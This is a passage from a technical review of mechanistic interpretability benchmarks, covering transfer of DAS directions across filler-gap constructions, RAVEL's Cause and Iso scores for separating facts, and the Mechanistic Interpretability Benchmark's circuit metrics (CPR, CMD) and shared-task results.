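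They trained DAS directions on one construction, or on all but one, and compared the directions' effect on the constructions left out of training with their effect on two controls. The first control was subject-verb agreement, which spans a similar distance but involves no gap. In the second, the model had to continue an intransitive verb with a full stop or a transitive one with "him". Several filler-gap pairs have these same continuations, so a direction that only raised the score of the full stop would also succeed on this control. In Pythia-1.4b, transfer to unseen constructions was significantly higher than transfer to either control at every position of the single-clause sentences.

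The transfer was only partial, and it was stronger when both constructions had an animate filler ("who") or both had an inanimate one ("what"), although animacy plays no role in standard accounts of these constructions. Directions from single-clause sentences also transferred poorly to sentences with two clauses. They worked at the first three positions, where the model can't yet distinguish the two types, then lost most of their effect at the first verb and recovered towards the last.

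Boguraev and colleagues also found that rarer constructions tended to receive more transfer from others, and suggested that models process them with mechanisms learned from frequent ones. The trend is weak, since there were only seven constructions and two were clear exceptions. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (Desai and Nair, 2026) tested it on a small model trained on about 100 million words, roughly the language a child receives by the age of 12. The table shows the largest log odds-ratio across layers at the end of training.

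| Direction trained on | Tested on questions | Tested on topicalization |
|---|---|---|
| Questions (frequent) | 10.56 | 6.21 |
| Topicalization (rare) | 7.82 | 9.79 |

Desai and Nair found stronger transfer from the rare construction to the frequent one than in the other direction, the opposite of what they had expected. The difference disappeared in later checkpoints. They warn that punctuation may confound their results, because the continuations after a gap are full stops and question marks.

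All these transfer experiments rely on DAS, and Kumon and Yanaka tested how well its directions work on new sentences. They wrote two templates per construction and filled the second from a separate vocabulary. DAS directions in Pythia-1b failed on the second template, while patching whole activations, which involves no training, gave similar results on both. Because the second template changes both the words and the sentence frame, the experiment doesn't show which change caused the failure. DAS came closer to whole-activation patching when they applied it to the outputs of single attention heads. Yao and colleagues also found that the two methods gave similar results on their agreement head, where one DAS direction reproduced 71% of the effect of switching the subject's number and the head's whole output reproduced 68%.

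Ordinary patching, like DAS, points to a shared mechanism for filler-gap constructions. Using patching, Kumon and Yanaka found that the same three heads in the middle layers mattered across all seven constructions they tested. They found no such overlap for negative polarity items such as "any" and "ever", where the important components varied between eight contexts that allow these words, including conditionals, questions and superlatives. The sequence of steps that Arora and colleagues found for "No athlete" may therefore not apply to "any" in a question.

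Two constructions can share a head without sharing a direction, because one head can carry several kinds of information along different directions. When Kumon and Yanaka amplified the three filler-gap heads, the model also improved on BLiMP's tests of agreement across an intervening phrase or clause. But Boguraev and colleagues found that filler-gap directions transferred little to agreement. The heads may track relations between distant words in general, with a separate direction for each relation, although the two studies used Pythia models of different sizes.

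Yao and colleagues found a circuit for agreement, made up of 18 neurons and one attention head, using sentences like "The keys to the cabinet". Patching it produced a normalised effect of 0.83 on new sentences of this type. The effect was 0.89 and 0.80 with two kinds of relative clause in place of "to the cabinet", and 0.78 with nothing between the subject and the verb. But the circuit failed on templates with an added adverb.

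## How does RAVEL test whether one fact can be changed without changing others?

CausalGym scores a patch by how far it shifts the model between two continuations, such as "is" and "are". A patch that also changed other things about the subject could score just as well. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), short for "Resolving Attribute-Value Entanglements in Language Models", introduced a benchmark that measures such side effects. In each test, a researcher patches the part of an activation that supposedly carries one fact, such as a city's continent. The patch should change the model's answer about the continent but not its answers about the city's other attributes.

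### Entities, attributes and prompts

RAVEL covers five types of entity. Every entity has a value for each attribute of its type. For example, Paris has the value "Europe" for the attribute "continent".

| Entity type | Entities | Prompt templates | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 3,552 | 150 | Country, continent, language, time zone, latitude, longitude |
| Nobel laureate | 928 | 100 | Field, award year, birth year, country of birth, gender |
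| Verb | 986 | 60 | Definition, past tense, third-person singular, pronunciation |
| Physical object | 563 | 60 | Category, colour, size, texture |
| Occupation | 799 | 50 | Duty, industry, work location, gender bias |

Huang and colleagues chose attributes that depend on each other to different degrees. A city's country determines its continent, but not the other way round. Its time zone is a good clue to its country but doesn't determine it. Latitude and longitude are less correlated than either of these pairs, but both are numbers.

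RAVEL has two kinds of prompt. Attribute prompts stop where the model should state a value, as in "Paris is in the continent of". Some imitate database records, and some begin with worked examples for other cities. Entity prompts, which come from Wikipedia, only mention the entity, as in "Tokyo is a large city". The counterfactual input can be either kind, but the base input is always an attribute prompt because the test scores the model's answer.

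If both inputs were about the continent, the activation from the counterfactual input might contain an answer the model had already computed for that question. A sentence that only mentions Tokyo doesn't call for such an answer. If a patch from that sentence works, the model probably represents Tokyo's continent even when the input doesn't require it.

The two inputs can have entirely different wording, and replacing Paris with Tokyo changes all six attributes at once, so they are not a minimal pair. In RAVEL, the researcher has to isolate a property by choosing which part of the activation to patch, whereas in the IOI dataset the choice of sentences isolates it. As in CausalGym, the inputs can differ in length, since the patch goes from the last token of one entity's name to the last token of the other's.

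### Pairs whose answer should not change

Suppose a researcher has found a subspace, a set of directions in the residual stream, that seems to carry a city's continent. They run the model on "Tokyo is a large city", store the values along these directions at "Tokyo", and patch them into two base inputs:

- "Paris is in the continent of": the answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia".
- "People in Paris speak": the answer should remain "French".

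The second pair reveals errors that the first can't. If the researcher replaced the whole activation at "Paris", the model would treat the city as Tokyo. It would answer "Asia" to the first prompt, which counts as a success, but "Japanese" to the second, which counts as a failure. With only the first kind of pair, this method would seem to isolate the continent perfectly.

RAVEL has a score for each kind of pair. Let E be the entity in the base input and E′ the one in the counterfactual input, and write A(E) for E's value of attribute A. When the researcher patches the feature for A,

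Cause(A) = P(the answer about A is A(E′))

Iso(A) = average over all other attributes B of P(the answer about B is still B(E))

Disentangle(A) = ½ [Cause(A) + Iso(A)]

where P is the share of tested pairs. "Iso" is short for isolation. Huang and colleagues average the Disentangle score over the attributes of each entity type, then over the five types.

A patch that does nothing has an Iso score near 100% and a Cause score near 0, so its Disentangle score is about 50%. Scores near 50% are therefore no evidence that a method has found anything.

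Because Iso is an average, it can also be high when two attributes are not separated at all. For example, a latitude feature that always changed the longitude too, but none of the other four attributes, would still have an Iso score of 80%. With a perfect Cause score, its Disentangle score would be 90%.

### Unseen entities and unseen prompts

RAVEL has two test splits. One randomly assigns 50% of the entities to training, 25% to development and 25% to testing, with the same templates in all three sets. The other divides the templates in the same proportions and uses the same entities in all three.

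The two splits gave different results when Huang and colleagues trained linear probes to read attributes from activations in Llama2-7B. The probes identified country and longitude with 100% accuracy for cities seen in training but placed in new prompts. For new cities, accuracy fell to 78% for country and 13% for longitude. A probe that has seen every city in training can memorize each city's longitude, so success on new prompts alone doesn't show that it has found a general representation of longitude.

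### The original results

Huang and colleagues tested eight methods on Llama2-7B (2023), using the 2,800 entities on which it was most accurate. They patched the residual stream at layer 16 for cities and at layer 7 for the other entity types. The table gives Disentangle scores in percent.

| Method | What it patches | Unseen entities | Unseen prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full replacement | The whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
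| PCA | Directions of greatest variation | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | Features learned without labels | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial probe | The subspace a classifier relies on | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Neuron mask | A trained selection of neurons | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| DAS | A trained subspace | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task neuron mask | As above, with both kinds of pair | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| Multi-task DAS | As above, with both kinds of pair | 60.1 | 65.6 |

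Full replacement, PCA and the SAE scored below 50% on both splits, so leaving the model unchanged would have done about as well or better. Full replacement may score this low because many names have several tokens, and the patch doesn't change the earlier ones.

DAS trains a subspace of several directions here instead of CausalGym's single one. If the rows of a matrix W are k perpendicular directions of length 1, the patched activation is

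h(b) + WᵀW (h(c) − h(b))

With k = 1, this is the CausalGym formula. Huang and colleagues tried values of k from 32 to 2,048 in a model with 4,096-dimensional activations.

Ordinary DAS trains only on pairs whose answer should change, so nothing discourages it from choosing a subspace that carries other facts too. Multi-task DAS, which Huang and colleagues introduced with the benchmark, adds the pairs whose answer should stay the same:

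loss(A) = L(A) + average over all other attributes B of L(B)

L(A) is the ordinary DAS loss on prompts about A, and L(B) is the same loss on prompts about B, with the base entity's own value as the right answer. For cities in unseen prompts, the method caused fewer side effects, raising the average Iso score from 40.6% to 85.9%, but it also changed the intended answer less often, lowering the Cause score from 75.3% to 55.4%.

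For verbs, the losses outweighed the gains. On unseen verbs, the Cause score for the past tense fell from 92.0% to 1.2%, and the overall verb score fell from 51.8% to 49.5%, no better than leaving the model unchanged. The model may form both "sang" and "sings" from one representation of "sing", so there may be no separate past-tense fact to patch.

How well facts separate also depends on the layer. Using multi-task DAS, Huang and colleagues could change a city's country fairly reliably from layer 8, but the Iso score rose from about 50% there to 80% at layer 16.

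### Facts that resist separation

Country and language were hard to separate with all five supervised methods, and so were latitude and longitude. The scores for individual city attributes in unseen prompts show how multi-task training dealt with them:

| Attribute | DAS: Cause | DAS: Iso | Multi-task DAS: Cause | Multi-task DAS: Iso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 84.9 | 58.9 | 64.9 | 86.6 |
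| Country | 89.3 | 17.7 | 70.7 | 70.5 |
| Language | 54.0 | 27.7 | 20.0 | 90.3 |
| Time zone | 73.5 | 64.6 | 57.5 | 90.0 |
| Latitude | 77.6 | 33.9 | 57.0 | 88.0 |
| Longitude | 72.5 | 40.9 | 62.0 | 89.8 |

The language feature from multi-task DAS left the other attributes unchanged in 90.3% of tests, largely because it had little effect at all: it changed the language in only 20.0%. For latitude, the Iso score could be 88.0% even if the patch changed 60% of the longitude answers and nothing else.

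This difficulty may come from the model. If the model works out the language of Paris from its country, then changing the country to Japan should also change the language to Japanese. Huang and colleagues call such consequences "ripple effects". RAVEL would then penalise a method for changing the language, even if the method had correctly located the country. Five methods with different training objectives struggled with the same pairs, which supports this explanation. But all five used the same entities and patched the same token, so a shared limitation in the setup could also explain their results.

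Correlated data could produce the same pattern for country and language. Most pairs of cities that differ in language also differ in country, so a subspace that mixes the two fits most of the training pairs whose answer should change. Pairs like Toronto and Montreal, which share a country but not a main language, would help distinguish the explanations. Correlation is a poor explanation of the pattern for latitude and longitude, which Huang and colleagues chose partly because they are only weakly related. For these attributes, the model may represent a location as a whole, or the methods may find directions that affect numerical answers in general.

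Some entanglement comes from how the answers are written. Time zones have names like "Asia/Shanghai", so a patch that changes the continent can also change the first word of the time zone. The continent feature found by ordinary DAS changed the time zone in 62% of tests.

How well two facts can be separated also depends on the method. In *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) tried to separate country from continent in a much smaller model. Swapping a trained selection of neurons scored about 70%, while DAS scored about 95% in the first seven layers. Both methods used the same model and data, so the two facts were entangled in the neurons but not in the best subspaces. The result also shows that two facts can be separable even if one logically determines the other. But the experiment used only 40 cities and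 split the pairs at random, so the test cities also appeared in training.

### Sparse autoencoders on RAVEL

The 2024 SAE result depends both on whether the SAE has features for single attributes and on whether the researcher picks the right ones. Huang and colleagues picked them with a linear classifier. Chaudhary and Geiger instead trained a mask that selects features by the effect of patching them. They tested four public SAEs, and the best did only as well as the model's own neurons.

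SAEs also reproduce activations imperfectly, which can make the model answer wrongly even before anything is patched. In the first layer that Chaudhary and Geiger examined in detail, replacing activations with the best SAE's reconstruction preserved about 95% of the model's knowledge of cities, while the worst SAE's reconstruction preserved almost none.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, made RAVEL one of eight tests for comparing SAEs. They trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs on two models, Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. Their version uses the trained mask, with 7,000 training pairs divided equally between the two kinds and 3,000 test pairs. It covers only two entity types with three attributes each:

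- cities: country, continent and language
- Nobel laureates: country of birth, field and gender

This selection keeps the difficult pair of country and language but drops latitude and longitude, so the scores are not comparable with those from 2024. Karvonen and colleagues trained multi-task DAS together with a mask as an upper reference point, and this combination scored 87%.

Matryoshka SAEs, which learn features at several levels of generality, did best on RAVEL among SAEs with 20 to 200 active features per token, the range researchers normally prefer because it makes SAEs easier to interpret. But scores tended to be higher for SAEs with more than 400. Similarly, in *AdaptiveK* (2025), some competing SAEs matched or exceeded the score of the paper's own design, but only with over 1,000 active features. *C²R* (2026) introduces a training method that reduces two known defects of SAEs, including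 the splitting of one concept across several features. Its RAVEL scores were about the same as those of ordinary SAEs, so reducing these defects didn't make facts easier to separate.

A high score also doesn't show that the selected features contain everything the model represents about an attribute. Karvonen and colleagues point out that changing a few features can be enough to change an answer, even if the concept is spread over many more. So they added tests that set features to zero, which removes a concept only if the researcher has found all the features that carry it.

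### Choosing the token to patch

Huang and colleagues patched only the last token of each name, and SAEBench does the same. Models often gather information about an entity at that token, but not for every entity, and an attribute may be spread over several tokens. A low score can therefore mean that the fact is at other tokens.

In *HyperDAS*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to choose which tokens to patch. The network takes a description such as "the country of a city" and the model's activations on both inputs, then selects the tokens and constructs a 128-dimensional subspace. On Llama3-8B, HyperDAS scored an average of 84.7%, compared with 76.0% for multi-task DAS, but used about 2.4 times as much computation. HyperDAS patched more than one token in 53% of cases.

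These figures measure performance only on unseen prompts, because every test entity also appeared in training. Sun and colleagues used two of the four verb attributes and three of the four occupation attributes, so the averages don't show how much Llama3-8B differs from Llama2-7B.

HyperDAS could get a high Iso score, which is measured on pairs whose answer should not change, without separating any facts. It had access to the base input, so it learned to patch when the prompt matched the target attribute and to do nothing otherwise. Sun and colleagues therefore hid the mention of the attribute and all later tokens from HyperDAS. Some clues may remain, because worked examples such as "write: wrote; look: looked" reveal the attribute before the entity appears.

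Another reason for doubt is that, for city names of three tokens, HyperDAS usually took the value from the last token of the counterfactual name but inserted it at the second-to-last token of the base name. If the model represents a fact at a particular place, reading and changing it should involve the same place. Sun and colleagues trained a symmetric version that encourages this. The average of its Cause and Iso scores is 84% for cities, compared with 82% for the asymmetric version and 67% for multi-task DAS. For verbs, the symmetric version scored only 63%, the asymmetric one 96% and multi-task DAS 77%. The improvement over multi-task DAS for cities seems to come from choosing better tokens, while the high verb score depends on treating the two inputs differently.

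Selecting tokens left open whether latitude can be changed without changing longitude. HyperDAS constructed highly similar subspaces for the two, although it could have constructed a separate one for each.

A symmetric version of HyperDAS for all entity types together shows the weakness of the Disentangle score. It changed the intended answer in only 2% to 22% of tests, depending on the entity type, but still scored 54.8% because it changed almost nothing else.

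### Recent changes to the labels and the averages

Multi-task DAS needs an expected answer for every training pair. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) gets these answers from the model. The researcher supplies only a list of possible answers and a rule for setting the target. If the base prompt asks about the patched attribute, the target is the probabilities that the model assigns to the listed answers for the counterfactual entity. Otherwise, the target is the model's unpatched probabilities for the base input. Training therefore requires no correct answers and can include questions that the model gets wrong. On MIB, which contains a subset of RAVEL, the method performed about as well as supervised training when both used equal data and training.

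*Can LLMs Faithfully Solve Ontology Engineering Tasks?* (2026) applies the Cause and Iso scores to axioms, the formal statements that relate classes in an ontology. It averages each score within each group of prompts and then across groups, so that groups with many usable examples don't dominate the result.

An average also can't distinguish a feature that works for some inputs and fails for others from one that is equally unreliable for all. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, look for groups of inputs within which at least 98% of pairs give the predicted answer when patched in both directions. They first tried this on a version of GPT-2 small they had trained to compute "(a and b) or c". Patching one feature that appeared to carry the final answer succeeded on about 78% of pairs, but it worked reliably mainly when "a and b" was false, so the answer depended only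 on c. They then applied the same procedure to factual recall with RAVEL.

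## What does the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark fix, and what do its scores show?

CausalGym and RAVEL compare methods for finding where a model represents a known property, but researchers who search for whole circuits had no common test. Many tried a new method on one or two tasks, with their own counterfactual inputs and measure of success, so their results were hard to compare. In *MIB* (2025), Mueller, Geiger and colleagues introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which fixes the tasks, models, input pairs and metrics so that only the method varies.

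MIB has two tracks. The circuit track tests methods for finding the components and connections a model uses to perform a whole task. The variable track tests methods for finding where a model represents one quantity from a proposed algorithm, such as the carry digit in addition.

### Tasks, models and test sets

| Task | Example | Training inputs | Inputs in each test set | Counterfactuals per input |
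|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" | 10,000 | 1,000 | 8 |
| Arithmetic | "The sum of 27 and 64 is:" | 34,400 addition, 17,400 subtraction | 1,000 per operation | 7 |
| Multiple choice | "A box is brown. What color is a box?" | 110 | 50 | 9 |
| ARC | "How does a tiger get stripes?" | 2,251 easy, 1,119 challenge | 1,188 easy, 586 challenge | 4 |

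ARC, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, contains school science questions with four options each. In the simpler multiple-choice task, the prompt contains the answer. Mueller and colleagues chose IOI and arithmetic because many researchers had studied them, and the two multiple-choice tasks because few had. The variable track also includes part of RAVEL.

The four models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. A model must be able to do a task before researchers can look for the mechanism behind it, so MIB doesn't test every combination of model and task. GPT-2 small, for instance, answers only 6% of the simple multiple-choice questions correctly and is tested only on IOI.

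Each of the four tasks has a public and a private test set. Researchers can develop a method on the public set, but to enter the leaderboard they must upload their circuits or features for scoring on the private set.

### A fixed counterfactual for every input

Mueller and colleagues supply the counterfactual inputs with the data, so every method uses the same pairs. They write that "the counterfactual input defines the task to a large extent". For example, if the counterfactual replaces a name in an IOI sentence with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random one, rather than producing the right name from the whole vocabulary.

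The pairs for ARC narrow the task considerably. Its questions share no template, so a program can't change their content and still supply the right answer. The four counterfactuals therefore change only the order of the options, their labels or both. The two inputs in a pair contain the same science question, so patching can trace how the model gets from the right option to its label, but not how it identifies the right option.

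The IOI sentences use 43 templates, 166 first names, 247 places and 319 objects, compared with 15 templates and 100 names in the original dataset. Mueller and colleagues took some of this material from the original, generated more with ChatGPT and checked it by hand. They split the templates and words into four non-overlapping groups, for the training set, the validation set and two test sets, so a method can't score well just by fitting particular names or templates. However, each set has only about 11 templates on average.

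Every IOI sentence comes with eight counterfactuals. In seven of them, one name still appears twice, but the names, their order or their roles change. The eighth replaces the second mention of the subject with a third name, and the circuit track uses only this one.

With this choice, both inputs have the same opening clause, so all activations before the second mention are identical. Leaving a component out of the circuit therefore doesn't lower the score if the component is needed only in that clause.

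### Scoring a circuit

A circuit consists of nodes, such as attention heads and MLPs, and edges, which carry one node's output to another's input. To test a circuit, Mueller and colleagues run the model on the base input but replace the activation of every edge outside the circuit with its activation on the counterfactual input. If the circuit contains everything the model uses to distinguish the two inputs, the output should hardly change.

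They measure this with a ratio called faithfulness. Let m be the logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one. Then

f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

where C is the circuit, N the full model and ∅ the empty circuit, in which every edge has its counterfactual activation. Suppose m is 3.5 for the full model and −0.5 for the empty circuit. A circuit with m = 2.5 has a faithfulness of 3/4 = 0.75. A circuit with m = 5.5 has a faithfulness of 1.5, because it favours the right answer more strongly than the full model. This can happen when the circuit leaves out components that work against that answer.

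Researchers can usually raise faithfulness by adding more edges, so comparing single circuits would depend on their size. Mueller and colleagues instead test each method at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and calculate two areas:

CPR = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk, for k from 0 to 1

Here Cₖ is the circuit with a share k of the edges. CPR, the circuit performance ratio, is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD, the circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. CPR suits researchers looking for the components that help with the task, while CMD suits those trying to reproduce the model's full behaviour, including the effects of components that hurt performance.

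For any set of circuits, CMD can't be smaller than the distance between CPR and 1, so a CPR of 3 means a CMD of at least 2. Mueller and colleagues build separate circuits for the two metrics. They add the edges with the highest scores to the CPR circuits, and the edges with the largest effects in either direction to the CMD circuits.

Large circuits dominate both areas. Half of the area comes from circuits with 50% to 100% of the edges, and only 1% from circuits with less than 1%. If a method's circuits recovered nothing up to 1% of the edges and reproduced the model perfectly from 2%, its CMD would be about 0.015, which looks excellent. For the same reason, the random baseline scores about 0.25 on CPR and 0.75 on CMD, the values for circuits that recover nothing until they include half of the edges and then improve linearly up to the full model.

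### Edge attribution patching

Measuring the effect of an edge exactly requires a separate run of the model for that edge, which takes too long in large models. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects together, from the activations on both inputs and one calculation of gradients. For an edge from node u to node v,

score = (a_u − a′_u) × ∂m/∂a_v

where a_u and a′_u are the outputs of u on the base and counterfactual inputs. The gradient ∂m/∂a_v is the rate at which the logit difference changes with the input to v. In a case with single numbers instead of vectors, suppose u outputs 2 on the base input and 5 on the counterfactual input, and m falls by 0.4 for every unit added to the input of v. The score is (2 − 5) × (−0.4) = 1.2, so patching this edge should lower the logit difference by 1.2.

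EAP treats the gradient as constant between the two activations, which is often a poor approximation in a network with many non-linear steps. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) reduces the error by averaging the gradient over several points between the two inputs. One version interpolates between the two sentences' input embeddings, and another interpolates between their activations, layer by layer.

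The table shows public test results for IOI. Its last column comes from a small model whose circuit is known.

| Method | GPT-2 small: CMD | GPT-2 small: CPR | Qwen-2.5: CMD | Known circuit: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 2.30 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| EAP, counterfactual activations | 0.03 | 1.20 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| EAP, average activations | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
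| EAP, optimal ablation | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.77 |
| EAP-IG, embeddings | 0.03 | 1.85 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.03 | 1.82 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Trained mask over edges | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.74 |

On average over all tasks and models, the embedding version of EAP-IG did best on both CMD and CPR. Exact patching led on GPT-2 small but did poorly on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because the method is slow, so they had to use fewer examples, and because it measures each edge alone, which may not predict the effect of removing many edges together.

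EAP's CMD on GPT-2 small was 0.03 with counterfactual activations and 0.29 with averages, but part of this gap comes from the test itself. The test replaces activations outside the circuit with counterfactual ones. EAP with counterfactual activations estimates the effects of that same replacement, while EAP with averages estimates the effects of a different one. If the averages come from ordinary IOI sentences, which all repeat a name, EAP could overlook edges that carry information about the repetition, even though the test's counterfactual inputs remove that repetition.

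Mueller and colleagues expected circuits found with counterfactual activations to do better, partly because discovery then resembles the test and partly because these activations isolate the difference between the paired inputs more precisely. The gap also depends on the model. For Llama on IOI, the two CMD scores were 0.01 and 0.04.

Most scores on the private test sets were close to the public ones. But for Llama on the harder ARC questions, the CPR of EAP and both versions of EAP-IG with counterfactual activations fell from 0.63–0.98 on the public set to 0.26–0.31 on the private set, about the level of random scores. Their CMD scores changed by at most 0.01. Both test sets come from the same collection of questions, so it is hard to treat these CPR values as evidence about the methods.

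### Checking against a known circuit

Researchers call a circuit complete if it contains all the components that contribute to the model's behaviour. A circuit can reproduce the behaviour without being complete, for instance when several components do the same job and one is enough. Some researchers have tried to measure completeness by removing the circuit and checking whether the behaviour disappears. Mueller and colleagues argue that this test is too easy to pass, because removing only part of a circuit can ruin performance. MIB can't score completeness when the true circuit is unknown.

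InterpBench, a 2024 benchmark, offers a partial solution. Gupta and colleagues trained its models to implement circuits they had designed by hand. Mueller and colleagues followed the same procedure to train a model with six layers and four heads per layer on a simplified version of the IOI circuit. Because they know which edges belong to this circuit, they can count both the edges a method misses and those it wrongly includes.

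Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen edge from the circuit above a randomly chosen edge outside it. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. EAP scored 0.73 with counterfactual activations and 0.78 with averages, so the advantage of counterfactual activations disappeared when the test no longer used the same replacement. The result comes from one tiny model and the difference is small, but it supports the view that matching the test's replacement explains part of the CMD gap.

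Exact patching scored only 0.28, worse than chance, although it had the best CMD on GPT-2 small. The two scores measure different things, because the known circuit contains every edge of the algorithm, whereas the CMD test requires only the edges whose activations differ between the two inputs in a way that affects the answer. A designed circuit in a small model may also be easier or harder to find than one that a large model learned from ordinary text.

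### Testing a causal variable

In the variable track, Mueller and colleagues propose an algorithm for each task, and the entrant looks for one of its variables in the model. For addition, the algorithm adds the ones digits, carries 1 if the result is 10 or more, and adds the carry digit to the tens digits. Take 17 + 25 as the base input and 30 + 47 as the counterfactual input:

1. In 17 + 25, the ones digits give 7 + 5 = 12, so the carry digit is 1 and the answer is 42.
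2. In 30 + 47, the ones digits give 0 + 7 = 7, so the carry digit is 0.
3. Using this 0 in the first sum gives 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 tens and still 2 ones, so the algorithm's answer is 32.

The entrant takes the features that supposedly represent the carry digit in the run on 30 + 47 and patches them into the run on 17 + 25. If the model now answers 32, it behaves like the algorithm. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs on which the patched model and the patched algorithm give the same answer. Mueller and colleagues exclude pairs on which the unpatched model makes a mistake.

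Half of the addition pairs are random sums, such as the two above. The other half keep the tens digits and change the carry digit. *MIB* describes these pairs in one place as leaving the carry digit unchanged, but in its example, 17 + 75 and 11 + 71, the carry digit goes from 1 to 0.

Each kind of pair makes up for a weakness in the other. With random sums, the carry digit is the same in both inputs about half the time, so a patch that does nothing is right on about half of the pairs. In the 17 + 75 example, the algorithm's answer after the patch is 82, which is also the answer to 11 + 71, so a patch that copied the whole answer would look as if it had changed the carry digit. With the random sums above, copying would give 77 instead of 32. On an equal mix of the two kinds, doing nothing should score about 25% and copying the answer about 50%.

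The multiple-choice pairs separate two variables, the position of the right option and its label. Suppose the right option is "D. pink" in the base input, but is third in the list and labeled F in the counterfactual input. Patching the position should give C, the third label in the base input, while patching the label should give F. If "pink" only moved to third place and the labels stayed A to D, both patches would give C, and the test couldn't distinguish the two variables.

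### What the variable track found

The table shows results for Llama in percent. The main figure is the average over layers, and the figure in brackets is for the best layer. The "no patch" values are approximate and follow from the design of the pairs.

| Variable | No patch | Whole activation | Selected SAE features | Selected neurons | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right option | 33 | 46 (68) | 58 (65) | 66 (73) | 77 (91) |
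| Label of the right option | 0 | 77 (100) | 80 (99) | 86 (100) | 94 (100) |
| City's continent | 50 | 53 (62) | 64 (72) | 68 (80) | 75 (83) |
| City's country | 50 | 47 (53) | 50 (57) | 53 (59) | 58 (64) |
| City's language | 50 | 47 (57) | 55 (57) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) |
| Carry digit | 25 | 35 (45) | 38 (55) | 47 (58) | 54 (65) |

DAS had the highest average for every variable in the table. It is also the only one of these methods that learns its features from pairs labelled with the algorithm's answers. For SAE features and neurons (here, the unmodified dimensions of an activation), the labelled pairs only train a mask that selects among existing features. Mueller and colleagues therefore treat DAS as an upper reference point.

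Selecting SAE features worked no better than selecting neurons, although SAEs are meant to provide more meaningful units. MIB used public SAEs and added back the part of each activation that the SAE failed to reproduce, so reconstruction errors don't explain the result. SAEs trained differently might do better.

Some of the high scores are uninformative. Patching the whole activation at the last token in the last layer must transfer the label of the right option, because that activation determines the next token. For the city's country, DAS scored 58%, only 8 points above the unchanged model.

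The results for the carry digit are weak. All methods averaged between 29% and 33% on Gemma, which Mueller and colleagues consider chance level. DAS reached 65% in Llama's best layer. On the pairs that keep the addends' tens digits the same, DAS seemed to locate the carry digit in the middle layers, but it had probably found the answer's tens digit, which always changes with the carry digit on these pairs. On random sums, DAS failed completely. The models may not represent a carry digit at all, or may represent it in a form that no linear method can isolate.

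For IOI, the algorithm predicts a logit difference instead of a word. Mueller and colleagues repeated the experiment on the name and position signals in the four S-inhibition heads and obtained similar weights:

logit difference ≈ 2.005 × position + 0.768 × name + 0.048

They then tested whether the two signals can be patched separately. Patching whole heads worked best with three heads for position and the fourth for the name, giving mean squared errors of 2.45 and 2.82 respectively. DAS reduced these to 2.20 and 2.08. A mean squared error of 2.20 means that predictions are typically off by about 1.5, which is large compared with the 2.8 that the formula predicts for an unpatched sentence. So the signals are partly separable, but the algorithm describes their effect only roughly.

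### The 2025 shared task and later entries

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, used MIB for a competition in 2025. Four teams entered ten methods, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*.

In the circuit track, one team averaged the edge scores of EAP, both versions of EAP-IG and a trained mask. This combination had a CPR of 2.43 for GPT-2 small on IOI, compared with 2.30 for the best baseline, and 1.88 for Qwen, against 1.63. Another team recalculated the edge scores on resampled training data, removed edges whose effect was sometimes positive and sometimes negative, and changed how the remaining edges are selected. Its entry had CMD scores of 0.01 to 0.04 on IOI, but it had 0.45 for Llama on the simple multiple-choice task, where plain EAP had 0.09.

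The margins are uncertain because the organisers scored the entries on the private test sets, but their baseline figures match those that *MIB* gives for the public sets. On the private set, exact patching scored 2.39 for GPT-2 small, which would reduce the winning margin from 0.13 to 0.04.

One team entered the variable track, extending DAS with non-linear functions. Its simpler method passes the features through a function that compresses large values, and its other method adds a small neural network during training. For Llama, the simpler method raised the average for a city's country from 58% to 70%, for its continent from 75% to 84% and for its language from 63% to 72%. The other method did about equally well. On the carry digit, the team entered only the simpler method, which scored 53%, no better than ordinary DAS.

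Researchers have continued to test circuit methods on MIB in 2026. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) evaluated RelP, which attribution methods can use in place of the gradient. For Llama, RelP had the best CMD on three tasks and the second-best on the other two. In September, *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) claimed that a method which learns importance scores ranked first on the official leaderboard, with an average of 5.6.

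This average must be a CPR, because a CMD of 5.6 would be far worse than random. A CPR this high means that, averaged over all sizes, the circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the full model does. Such circuits are useful for finding components that promote an answer, but they reproduce the model's behaviour badly, since a CPR of 5.6 implies a CMD of at least 4.6.

In October, *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) directly compared its own method with a set of circuits from *Matryoshka attribution* on twelve combinations of model and task. The Matryoshka circuits had the higher CPR, mostly because their faithfulness exceeded 1. However, the sum of 1 − CMD over the twelve combinations was 9.1 for the Hydra method and 1.0 for the Matryoshka circuits. These totals correspond to average CMD scores of about 0.24 and 0.92, so the Matryoshka circuits were worse than the random baseline on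 CMD. The best method on MIB therefore depends on whether a researcher cares about CPR or CMD.

### Maps that can fit any algorithm

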